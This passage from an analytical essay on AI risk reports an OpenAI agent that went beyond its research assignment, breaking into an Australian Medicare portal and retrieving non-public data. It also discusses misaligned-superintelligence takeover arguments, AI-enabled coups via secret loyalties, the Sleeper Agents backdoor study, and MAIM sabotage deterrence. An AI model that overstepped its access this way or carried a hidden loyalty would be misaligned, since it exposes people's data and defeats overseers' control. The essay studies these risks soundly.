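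American officials chose something faster and weaker. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed an agreement that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company is to monitor its models, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor are to check that these controls work, and an independent committee of the board is to oversee the arrangement. But *US AI accord* (Kumari) notes that the agreement creates no new law, no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Because nobody has to agree on penalties, a voluntary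 accord can take effect within weeks, but a company that falls behind a rival can also drop it.

#### The Medicare breach

A small incident in Australia gives unusually precise evidence about how fast companies and officials react. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces it through emails and text messages that the government later released:

- **19 June 2026:** An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending without the usual safeguards, hacks into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieves non-public data.
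- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after searching back through billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips.
- **11 September:** Staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** They confirm that the vulnerability exists.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute hear about it, nine days after the email.

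The whole process took 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then at least 29 to report it. A law requiring a report within three days of finding the breach would have saved about 26 days, but most of the delay would have remained, because the law wouldn't have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company admitted to the inquiry that its initial responses "fell short". OpenAI and Anthropic also told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting and conceded that they currently decide whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s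 OpenAI*. This kind of control failure belongs more to the destroyer route than to the inventor route, but it is relevant here because officials would have to detect, report and understand a dangerous invention in much the same way.

### Would a warning speed things up?

People who are more hopeful about institutions point out that governments often move slowly because nothing has gone wrong yet. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link within eight months and a partial ban on nuclear tests within ten.

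Australia also moved quickly once its leaders knew. The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported an urgent review on 24 September, five days after the prime minister's office heard of the breach. By the end of the month, officials had ordered departments to check the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, and Albanese promised "mandatory" safeguards for AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

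Governments can announce a rule much faster than they can enforce it. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that officials have agreed only to consider reporting requirements, with no duty or start date yet. The government plans to bring its bill to parliament in 2027. It decided to legislate national AI standards in July, before it knew of the Medicare breach, so the incident probably strengthened and hastened an existing plan. The government will also need people who can test the models and investigate incidents, and training them takes time. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where it would find them.

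Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to compare arguments about AI risk in a long-running podcast. One pair of speakers was Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun argues that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy replies that people can recover from a cybersecurity mistake but not from an existential disaster. Koçak and colleagues find that the two agree about the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

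The record LeCun cites is real, but it comes from dangers that left people able to respond. A warning helps only if the first incident is small, somebody notices it, and the response comes before the next one. The Medicare breach was small, but it nearly went unnoticed. A germ that kills most of the people it infects might meet none of these conditions. Warnings can also be ambiguous, or hidden, as the Sverdlovsk leak was for 13 years.

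### Could AI speed up the institutions?

If AI makes inventors faster, it could also help officials read evidence, draft rules, find violations and negotiate. Some of this has begun. Information Age reported that in October 2026 security researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, and Australian agencies took several websites down and urgently repaired them. OpenAI has searched billions of agent runs for break-ins, which it could hardly have done by hand.

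The same software is available to attackers. Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This is a politician's rounded figure, and researchers would need to specify which flaws they had counted. If it is roughly right, OpenAI's email went unread for more than three times as long as an attacker would have needed to exploit a newly discovered flaw. An automated system could have read the email in a second and woken an official, if someone had given it permission to do so.

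MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent advisers to help significantly, but they think the speed of human brains and institutional schedules would still limit good decisions. They therefore want governments to act before the acceleration starts and remove unnecessary obstacles to using advanced AI. Removing them seems sensible for work officials can check, such as searching records or comparing drafts of a treaty. It is riskier when the advice is too complicated to check and comes from a system made by a company those officials are regulating.

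AI advice would do little where the delay comes from disagreement. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree in 1946 because each side feared that the other would gain an advantage, not because they lacked clever drafts. Faster advice might only have brought them to the same deadlock sooner. AI could help more by making inspections cheap and reliable enough for suspicious governments to accept, but those methods would have to be developed before the weapon arrived.

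### Is existing law enough?

A government doesn't need a new statute for every new weapon. Murder, terrorism, hacking and the possession of biological weapons are already crimes in many countries, whatever tools people use. Courts can also apply old rules about negligence to new products. These existing laws are good evidence against the claim that AI operates in a legal vacuum, and they often make the pacing problem smaller than a count of new AI laws suggests.

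The answer becomes doubtful in the Medicare case. The Australian Federal Police said they did not open a criminal investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke the law, and according to Information Age, Albanese gave no direct answer when reporters asked. But hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and no person seems to have told the agent to break in. The review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence, which would make a company liable if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop.

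Intent would rarely be hard to prove in the inventor route, because a person who orders a machine to design a plague plainly means harm. Prosecutors could charge that person under existing laws, but normally only after the release. The threat of punishment is also unlikely to deter the apocalyptic residual, who are by definition willing to accept severe consequences. Existing law can stop such a person only if police learn of the plan in time, or if the law already controls the materials and services the plan needs. Legislators don't know which materials and services to control for a weapon nobody has thought of yet.

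## Would a race to superintelligence make great-power war more likely?

Nobody can punish a nuclear-armed state for plotting an attack the way courts can punish a citizen. States can also do enormous damage without wanting to, because each fears what the other is about to do, which Bostrom calls a Type-2a vulnerability. A race to superintelligence could create that fear before anyone had built a superintelligent system.

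### Decisive strategic advantage

The fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all others. AI might automate research and put one country's weapons decades ahead of everyone else's. That country's economy could grow so fast that no rival could match its military spending. AI could help its hackers shut down a rival's power, communications and armed forces simultaneously. The country could also learn to find or stop a rival's nuclear weapons, leaving the rival unable to retaliate.

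Whether a race to superintelligence makes great-power war more likely depends mainly on whether the weaker state can still retaliate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which leaves the weaker state's nuclear deterrent intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which removes it and leaves that state at the winner's mercy, perhaps permanently. Wealth alone does not give a country that kind of control. The American economy is almost 15 times as large as Russia's and almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to get either country to do what it wants (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025, *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence*).

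Even a monopoly on the strongest weapon may not bring control. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy noted that the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for several years after 1945 and did not use them to dominate the Soviet Union. The example is weaker than it looks because the United States had only a few dozen bombs for most of that time, and superintelligence might give a much larger lead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong essay, gives a more than 50% chance that a country would gain a decisive advantage if it alone built superintelligence, but includes no calculation.

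In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the RAND research institute argue that the pursuit of advanced AI could cause instability whether or not anyone succeeds, because leaders need only believe that a rival is about to pull ahead. Instability is one of the five problems they list. The others are sudden "wonder weapons", broader shifts in national power, non-experts who can make weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that act on their own.

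### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

War destroys things that both sides want, so they should usually be able to find a deal that leaves each of them better off than fighting would. James Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that one reason rational governments sometimes fail to find such a deal is that a state may be unable to bind itself to keep it.

Suppose states A and B are competing for a prize. A has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but because B is ahead in AI, that chance will soon fall to 20%. A war would cause each side losses worth 10% of the prize.

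1. If A fights now, it can expect 50% − 10% = 40% of the prize.
2. Later, B will have an 80% chance of winning, so it can expect 70% from a war and will not accept less in a deal. The most that A can get is 30%.
3. A therefore does better by fighting now, even though the war wastes a fifth of the prize.

Both would prefer a different outcome. B can expect only 40% from a war today, so it would promise A 45% forever in return for peace. But A knows that nothing will make B keep the promise once B is stronger. The war therefore happens even though neither government is malicious or mistaken about the other.

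In this example, A fights if the coming fall in its chance of winning (30 points) is larger than the two sides' combined cost of war (20 points). Fearon derives a similar condition for pre-emptive war, in which the advantage of striking first tempts states to attack. He compares the two states to gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't build trust between them, because the victim of a betrayal may not be alive to punish it. Robert Powell (2006) argues that preventive war and pre-emptive attack have the same basic mechanism.

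#### Doubt and speed

A may not be sure that B will pull ahead. If the balance of power doesn't shift, A could get as much as 60% in a deal, because B can expect only 40% from fighting. If A always gets the best deal available, it should wait as long as the chance of a shift is below two-thirds. If the two sides instead split the savings from peace evenly, A gets 50% without the shift and 20% with it, and it should wait only if the chance is below one-third. Doubt about the shift therefore makes peace more likely, but how much more depends on how well A expects to bargain.

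The risk of war also depends on how quickly AI's benefits arrive. In *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI consider a country that is permanently behind in AI and must choose whether to attack the leader's AI programme. If AI's benefits grow gradually as countries spend more on it, the weaker country loses by attacking. If they come abruptly and bring a decisive advantage, it has a much stronger reason to attack. A gradual shift also gives the leader time to make concessions while the weaker country can still enforce them.

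#### Sharing the gains

If B could guarantee A more than 40%, A would have no reason to fight. Superintelligence might also enlarge the prize. If the prize doubled, the 30% that A could still demand would be worth 60% of today's prize, and A would do better to wait.

This works only while A can still put up serious resistance. If B had a decisive advantage, A would have almost no chance of winning, and B could defeat it with almost no losses. A could then demand only a tiny share of the wealth, which might be very little even if the total were enormous, so A would depend entirely on B's goodwill.

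The LessWrong essay therefore describes credible commitments as the most important way to reduce the risk. It suggests better lie detection, which might show that leaders mean to keep a treaty, or AI that refuses to help its own government disempower other countries. Lie detection would not help much if honest leaders later changed their minds or lost office. An AI that refuses could work better, but the rival government would have to verify that nobody had secretly retrained it.

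#### Hidden strength

Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states hide their strength. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan and did not believe it would dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at about even. Japan could not correct the Russians simply by claiming its army was strong, and revealing its war plans would have made winning harder.

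A lead in AI would be even harder to show or to judge. Satellites can photograph data centres but not the algorithms running inside them. A country could prove that its model is dangerous by demonstrating it, but this might help a rival copy the model or frighten the rival into attacking. According to the LessWrong essay, more openness would probably reduce the risk of war overall, but could increase it.

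History suggests that the damage expected from war restrains governments a great deal. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to strike back with. In the example above, if each side lost 20% of the prize by fighting instead of 10%, A could expect only 30% from fighting now and could get as much as 40% in a later deal, so it would wait. Each side would lose far more in a nuclear war. Full-scale preventive war between nuclear powers is therefore tempting only to a government that expects to escape retaliation.

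### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

A country has a **second-strike capability** if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker. Weapons on submarines are usually the most likely to survive. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait to find out whether a radar warning is real before deciding whether to launch. Its rival also has little reason to strike first.

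Submarines are safe because they are hard to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for submarines instead. Modern submarines make very little noise, and the ocean is large and noisy. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single submarine could lose most of its cities.

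#### How AI might find the submarines

Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress. The United States is planning twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, sensing would be about 50 years beyond what planners would normally expect at the end of that submarine's service life.

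The tenfold rate is an assumption, but the paper suggests how better sensing might work. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Superconductors can detect very small disturbances, but they need extreme cold, which makes them hard to use at sea. AI might help find materials that work at higher temperatures, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. AI could also combine magnetic readings with sonar and with satellite images of the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface.

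Submarines are only one part of the problem for an attacker, who would also have to deal with the rest of the nuclear force.

| What protects retaliation | How AI might weaken it | What the owner could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden submarines | Combine faint signals from many sensors | Decoys, jamming, patrols close to home |
| Missile launchers on trucks | Search satellite images quickly | Netting, decoys, faster driving |
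| Command networks | Break in and delay orders | Deep bunkers, separate networks, orders written in advance |
| Missiles too numerous to stop | Track warheads and recognise decoys | More missiles and decoys, other means of delivery |

#### The case that deterrence would hold

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence would probably survive. Many of the countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads or building fake trucks, are cheap and do not require a lead in AI. Missile defence is far more expensive. Winter-Levy said American officials were discussing a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

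Cutting off a country's leaders from their forces might not be enough to prevent nuclear retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions for what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter so that its forces could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

An attacker would have to defeat all of this at once, without a rehearsal. Suppose ten enemy submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all ten is about 60%. At 99% each, it rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one-in-ten chance of nuclear retaliation.

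The chances might not be independent, however. A breakthrough in sensing could expose every submarine, which makes complete success more plausible than the calculation suggests. But if one decoy could fool every sensor, a single hidden flaw could also ruin the whole attack. A president who ordered the attack would have to risk the country on a system that had never been tested.

#### Where the case is weaker

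These reassurances assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress in AI could leave one side's weapons exposed for a time. Building millions of underwater sensors would alert the other side, but a better program for analysing existing satellite images might not. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also argues that a large AI lead could undermine the mutual vulnerability that has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s.

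Strategists also disagree about how successful a first strike would have to be. Many academics think that destroying 90% of an enemy's weapons is almost useless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A government that took this view might strike first even if it was far from certain of destroying every enemy weapon, especially if it already expected war.

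Fear of a disarming first strike could be dangerous long before any state could reliably carry one out. AI that could reliably find submarines might make a state less confident that it could retaliate, as the retired general John Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect a worried state to build more warheads, drive its launchers faster, cut steps from its launch procedure, or let junior officers decide whether to launch. Each of these makes a disarming strike harder but an accident more likely. Nuclear states often promise to keep a human in control of launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that they have not agreed on what this means.

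The evidence therefore supports Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument that a disarming strike would be difficult more strongly than it supports confidence in peace. It also weakens the case for racing. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if deterrence holds, the winner of the race will not rule the world, and if it fails, everyone's security will be in grave danger whoever wins.

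### Sabotage as a deterrent

A state that would never risk nuclear war might still wreck a rival's computers. Hendrycks and colleagues think this possibility already deters any all-out attempt to dominate the world through AI. They call this deterrence **Mutual Assured AI Malfunction** (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals would want to stop such a project because its owner might lose control of the AI or use it against them.

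They describe a ladder of increasingly severe measures:

1. Spies read the developers' messages and learn what the project is doing.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly spoil training runs or steal the model.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Missiles hit the same targets.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that states could probably stop a rival's AI project with cyberattacks, without using missiles. A country could put its data centre underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and an insider could still sabotage the site. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities and accept inspections. AI systems might eventually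 carry out these inspections and report only whether a site obeys the rules, without revealing its secrets.

They also argue against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a US congressional commission has proposed. China could see such a project from space, and they don't expect China to wait for the result.

#### Could anyone see the threat in time?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that states may not be able to tell what their rivals are doing. Pruet and colleagues lend support to this objection, writing that outsiders may find it essentially impossible to see a discovery made inside a small data centre. A government could miss the decisive project, notice it too late or attack a harmless one. Spies would help, but a rival that caught them might hide its work better.

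#### What would justify an attack?

AI research has no threshold as clear as a nuclear explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about fully autonomous AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion". But companies are automating research gradually, so it is hard to say at what point another country should attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining thresholds among the "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and have no purely technical solution.

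#### Would the conflict stay small?

An attack on a power plant might cut off a hospital as well as a data centre, and the victim might see it as the start of a wider war. Secret sabotage creates a different risk, because a government whose training run fails for ordinary reasons may blame its rival. Such failures are common, which helps saboteurs avoid detection, but sabotage can't deter a government that doesn't notice it.

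The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it need not act unless its rival attacks. Under MAIM, a state has to act before the harm occurs, and on uncertain evidence. Even if it succeeds, it may only delay the rival, which still has its scientists and can try again.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff should not last for decades. They hope that fear of sabotage will persuade states to open their projects to inspection. Inspections are the most promising part of the proposal because they would make mistaken attacks less likely. Without them, MAIM is more convincing as a description of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep the peace.

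### Why racers take risks for everyone

A race could also end in disaster without any attack, because the competitors may neglect safety to finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first transformative AI to show how this could happen.

Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of caution between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus caution wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's caution, and otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

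With two teams that know each other's skill, the result is simple. Call the leader's advantage in skill d and its caution s.

1. The other team can win only by reducing its caution to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to it.
2. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e).
3. The other team therefore gives up only if s is no higher than d/e.

The leader is as cautious as it can be without losing its lead. If d is the leader's advantage and e is the enmity between the rivals, the chance of disaster is 1 − d/e, or zero if d is at least as large as e. Disaster is therefore most likely in close races between bitter enemies. With an advantage of 0.2, for example, the chance of disaster is 80% when e is 1, 60% when e is 0.5 and zero when e is 0.2.

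The model also explains why a team might gamble with other people's lives. If the only alternative were to let a perfectly careful rival win, a team would accept any risk of disaster smaller than e to win itself. If e is 0.3, it would accept almost a 30% chance of destroying everyone. A country that doesn't care which team wins gains nothing from this gamble but faces the same risk of disaster.

Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments would reason this way, as some people did in the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red". By contrast, they say, before the first atomic test the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, and a 30% risk would be 100,000 times higher.

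Armstrong and colleagues found that adding more teams or giving teams more information about everyone's skill can increase the danger. A team has less reason to cut its caution to exactly the level needed to win if it doesn't know how far ahead or behind it is. So although inspections might reassure a government that was considering war, developers could also learn from them that the race is close and be tempted to take more risks. Inspectors could reduce this problem by checking safety measures without publishing how capable each model is.

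The model's percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that caution always slows a team down and that the first team to finish wins everything. But some safety work makes AI more reliable and therefore more useful, so developers have their own reasons to do it. The model applies best to precautions that only cause delay, such as waiting months for more tests while a rival catches up.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

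On 25 September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments were due to hold their next exchange by November.

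The agreement did not mean that either side would slow down. The day after the American announcement, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and within days he promised never to "stifle" AI.

An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government network, as OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, Chinese officials might think they were under attack. American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened, much as the direct link created after the Cuban Missile Crisis was meant to let leaders clear up a false alarm. The explanation would help only if the company had noticed the break-in quickly and told the American government. OpenAI failed to notice the Medicare break-in quickly.

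Dialogue does much less to solve the commitment problem. Talking does not stop the eventual winner from using superintelligence against the loser, and neither government has a reliable way to check what the other is building. Negotiators could start with promises about things inspectors can verify now, such as the location and size of large data centres, while each country is still strong enough to make the other keep its word.

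## Which losses could never be undone?

A war between great powers could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave enough survivors to rebuild. So Premise 5, that some losses would be permanent, needs its own evidence.

### Four classes of existential catastrophe

Bostrom sorted permanent losses into four classes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defined them by technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum.

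| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before it reaches maturity | A plague that nobody survives |
| Permanent stagnation | People survive but never reach maturity | Civilisation collapses and never recovers |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity in a dismal way that nobody can put right | A tyranny that never ends |
| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good | A mature civilisation destroys itself in a war |

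Flawed realisation is the hardest class to recognise, because a society in this condition might look very successful. In one of Bostrom's examples, machines without consciousness replace humanity and build a wealthy civilisation that nobody experiences. Whether an outcome belongs in this class depends on what makes a future good, and people disagree about that.

Most disasters fall into none of the four classes. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, yet more people were alive in 1950 than in 1939. Many losses are permanent without being existential. Deaths cannot be reversed, and the Inca state never returned after the Spanish conquest, but humanity as a whole kept its prospects.

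Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step towards an existential outcome is not evidence for the whole path. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody stops the disaster and why no isolated group survives or adapts.

Even human extinction might not end civilisation permanently. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about half. Together, these estimates imply at most about a one-in-four chance that the region would stay empty. They are guesses, and they don't lessen the harm to the people who died, but they matter to anyone who, like Sagan, measures the loss mainly by the future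 lives that would never happen.

### Why permanence changes a decision

People usually learn what is safe by making mistakes, which works only if they survive them. Suppose each new invention makes the world 5% richer but carries a 1% chance of ending civilisation. Judged by expected wealth, every invention is a good bet, because 0.99 × 1.05 is about 1.04. But the chance that civilisation survives 100 inventions is 37%, and the chance that it survives 500 is less than 1%. Expected wealth keeps rising because the few surviving worlds would be enormously rich.

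Faster change makes this worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that hard-to-reverse decisions would come in quick succession, while institutions normally learn by trial and error over human lifetimes.

Permanence also gives people a reason to keep their options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which considers whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows what it is worth. Suppose a government could flood a valley to make a reservoir. The reservoir is worth 100 if built now and 80 if built in ten years. The untouched valley is equally likely to be worth nothing or 180, perhaps because a plant there yields a valuable drug. Ten years of study will show which.

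1. If the government floods the valley now, it gets 100.
2. If it promises never to flood the valley, it gets 90 on average.
3. If it waits, it keeps the valley in the good case (180) and builds the reservoir late in the bad case (80), which averages 130.

An official who compares only the first two choices will flood the valley, although waiting is worth 30 more. The chance to decide later with better information is worth 40, the difference between 130 and 90. Arrow and Fisher called this kind of benefit a "quasi-option value".

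Waiting isn't always best. The government should build now if the studies would reveal nothing, since waiting is then worth only 90, or if a ten-year delay would cut the value of the reservoir below 20. Waiting also keeps the option open only if nobody else can flood the valley in the meantime, and states in a race fear that their rivals will act first.

### Would civilisation recover from a collapse?

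On the inventor route, premise 5 depends heavily on whether survivors could rebuild. If a plague killed 99% of people, about 82 million would remain, roughly as many as were alive three thousand years ago. If it killed 99.99%, 820,000 would remain, and at 1% growth a year the population would take about 930 years to return to today's level. Estimates of the smallest population that can avoid serious inbreeding usually range from a few hundred to tens of thousands, so 820,000 people would be enough if they weren't too scattered.

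Survivors would also have a large head start on the first farmers, who spent thousands of years domesticating wild plants and animals. The survivors would find seeds, livestock, books, tools and plenty of refined metal in the ruins. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, which suggests that survivors who lost it could get it back.

Industry's return is less certain, because industry arose only once, in Britain, and then spread. Other societies might have industrialised a few centuries later without Britain, or it might have taken unusual luck, and we cannot tell which from a single case. MacAskill was optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), but he worried that people are using up the coal that is easiest to reach. Lewis Dartnell, a scientist who has written a guide to rebuilding civilisation, wrote in his essay *Out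 of the ashes* (2015) that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult, though charcoal and water power might replace some of it. Brazil smelts iron with charcoal on a large scale, but it has a modern economy and vast tree plantations.

Past collapses are weaker evidence than they seem about whether the world could recover from a global one. The city of Rome had about a million people at its height and did not have that many again until the 1930s. But Constantinople, China and many other places kept their cities and learning throughout, so Europeans could borrow from them. Nobody would be able to help after a worldwide collapse. Luke Kemp, who studies how societies fall, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that many earlier collapses left ordinary people freer or healthier, because they could go back to farming for themselves. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse,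 since few people now know how to feed themselves and modern weapons would still exist.

Recovery from a collapse depends as much on its cause as on the number of survivors. People can start planting once a single plague has passed, but mirror bacteria in the soil might keep killing crops and people for as long as anyone tried to farm. A society that did recover would have to invent the same dangerous technologies again, so it could collapse repeatedly, which Bostrom lists as a form of permanent stagnation.

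Humanity would probably survive most one-off disasters and return to farming. The evidence on whether people would return to industry is much weaker, and nobody can test this.

### Loss of control to a misaligned system

AI could also make an outcome permanent without any collapse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

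1. Developers don't write an AI system's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, and they don't know which goals this produces.
2. Goals that lead to good behaviour in training may lead somewhere strange afterwards. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because it supplied energy, and people now sweeten drinks with sucralose, which supplies almost none.
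3. A superintelligence with strange goals would want resources that people need, and would be able to take them.
4. Developers can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to take over. The methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

The fourth step is where irreversibility comes in, because the first serious failure would leave nobody able to correct it.

In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objects that this step requires a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to defend. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can learn from the weaker ones. This is a good objection, but gradual progress doesn't remove the problem entirely. Some system will still be the first that could rebel successfully, and it may behave well until then because an earlier rebellion would fail.

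The third step is also open to dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that control over resources could help a system achieve many goals, but they say it doesn't follow that every capable AI must seek power. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, which Forethought's *Our research* summarises, Elliott Thornley and MacAskill propose training AI to prefer a modest but likely gain to a gamble on a huge one. A misaligned system with this preference might accept payment for cooperating instead of risking a rebellion. Payment could work well while a rebellion would probably fail, but it gives much less protection against a system that is almost sure to win.

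OpenAI's agent in the Medicare case went beyond its assignment. This is evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, but not that a system could hold power against people trying to shut it down. Yudkowsky and Soares are most convincing about what would follow if a hostile superintelligence took power, since it could anticipate attempts to remove it. They are less convincing that such a takeover is almost certain.

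People also have to judge how bad the result would be. MacAskill points out that an AI that disempowered or killed everyone would probably build a civilisation. Calling this outcome an existential catastrophe assumes that the AI's civilisation would be worse than one directed by people. Most people would agree that it would be, but this is a judgement about values, which evidence about AI's abilities can't settle.

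### Seizure of power by a small group

A perfectly obedient system could be just as dangerous in the wrong hands. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse to obey. In August 1991, a coup by hardliners in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check, even in an established democracy. According to Forethought, they describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with machines loyal only to one person. People running an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. A few senior people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves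 and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

If a president replaced most of an army's soldiers, the army would notice and have time to object. A secret loyalty in an AI model would be harder to notice. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this hidden behaviour, so it may also fail to remove a secret loyalty. The researchers planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment is not evidence that anyone has done this in earnest.

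A coup in one country would not be an existential catastrophe. The new rulers would still face other governments, and earlier dictatorships have nearly all ended through defeat, revolt, succession or reform. The loss would be permanent only if the group gained a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world or found a way to hold its share of power indefinitely. MacAskill adds that people who seize absolute power are more likely than others to be cruel, so the average outcome would probably be worse than under a dictator picked at random.

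### Gradual disempowerment

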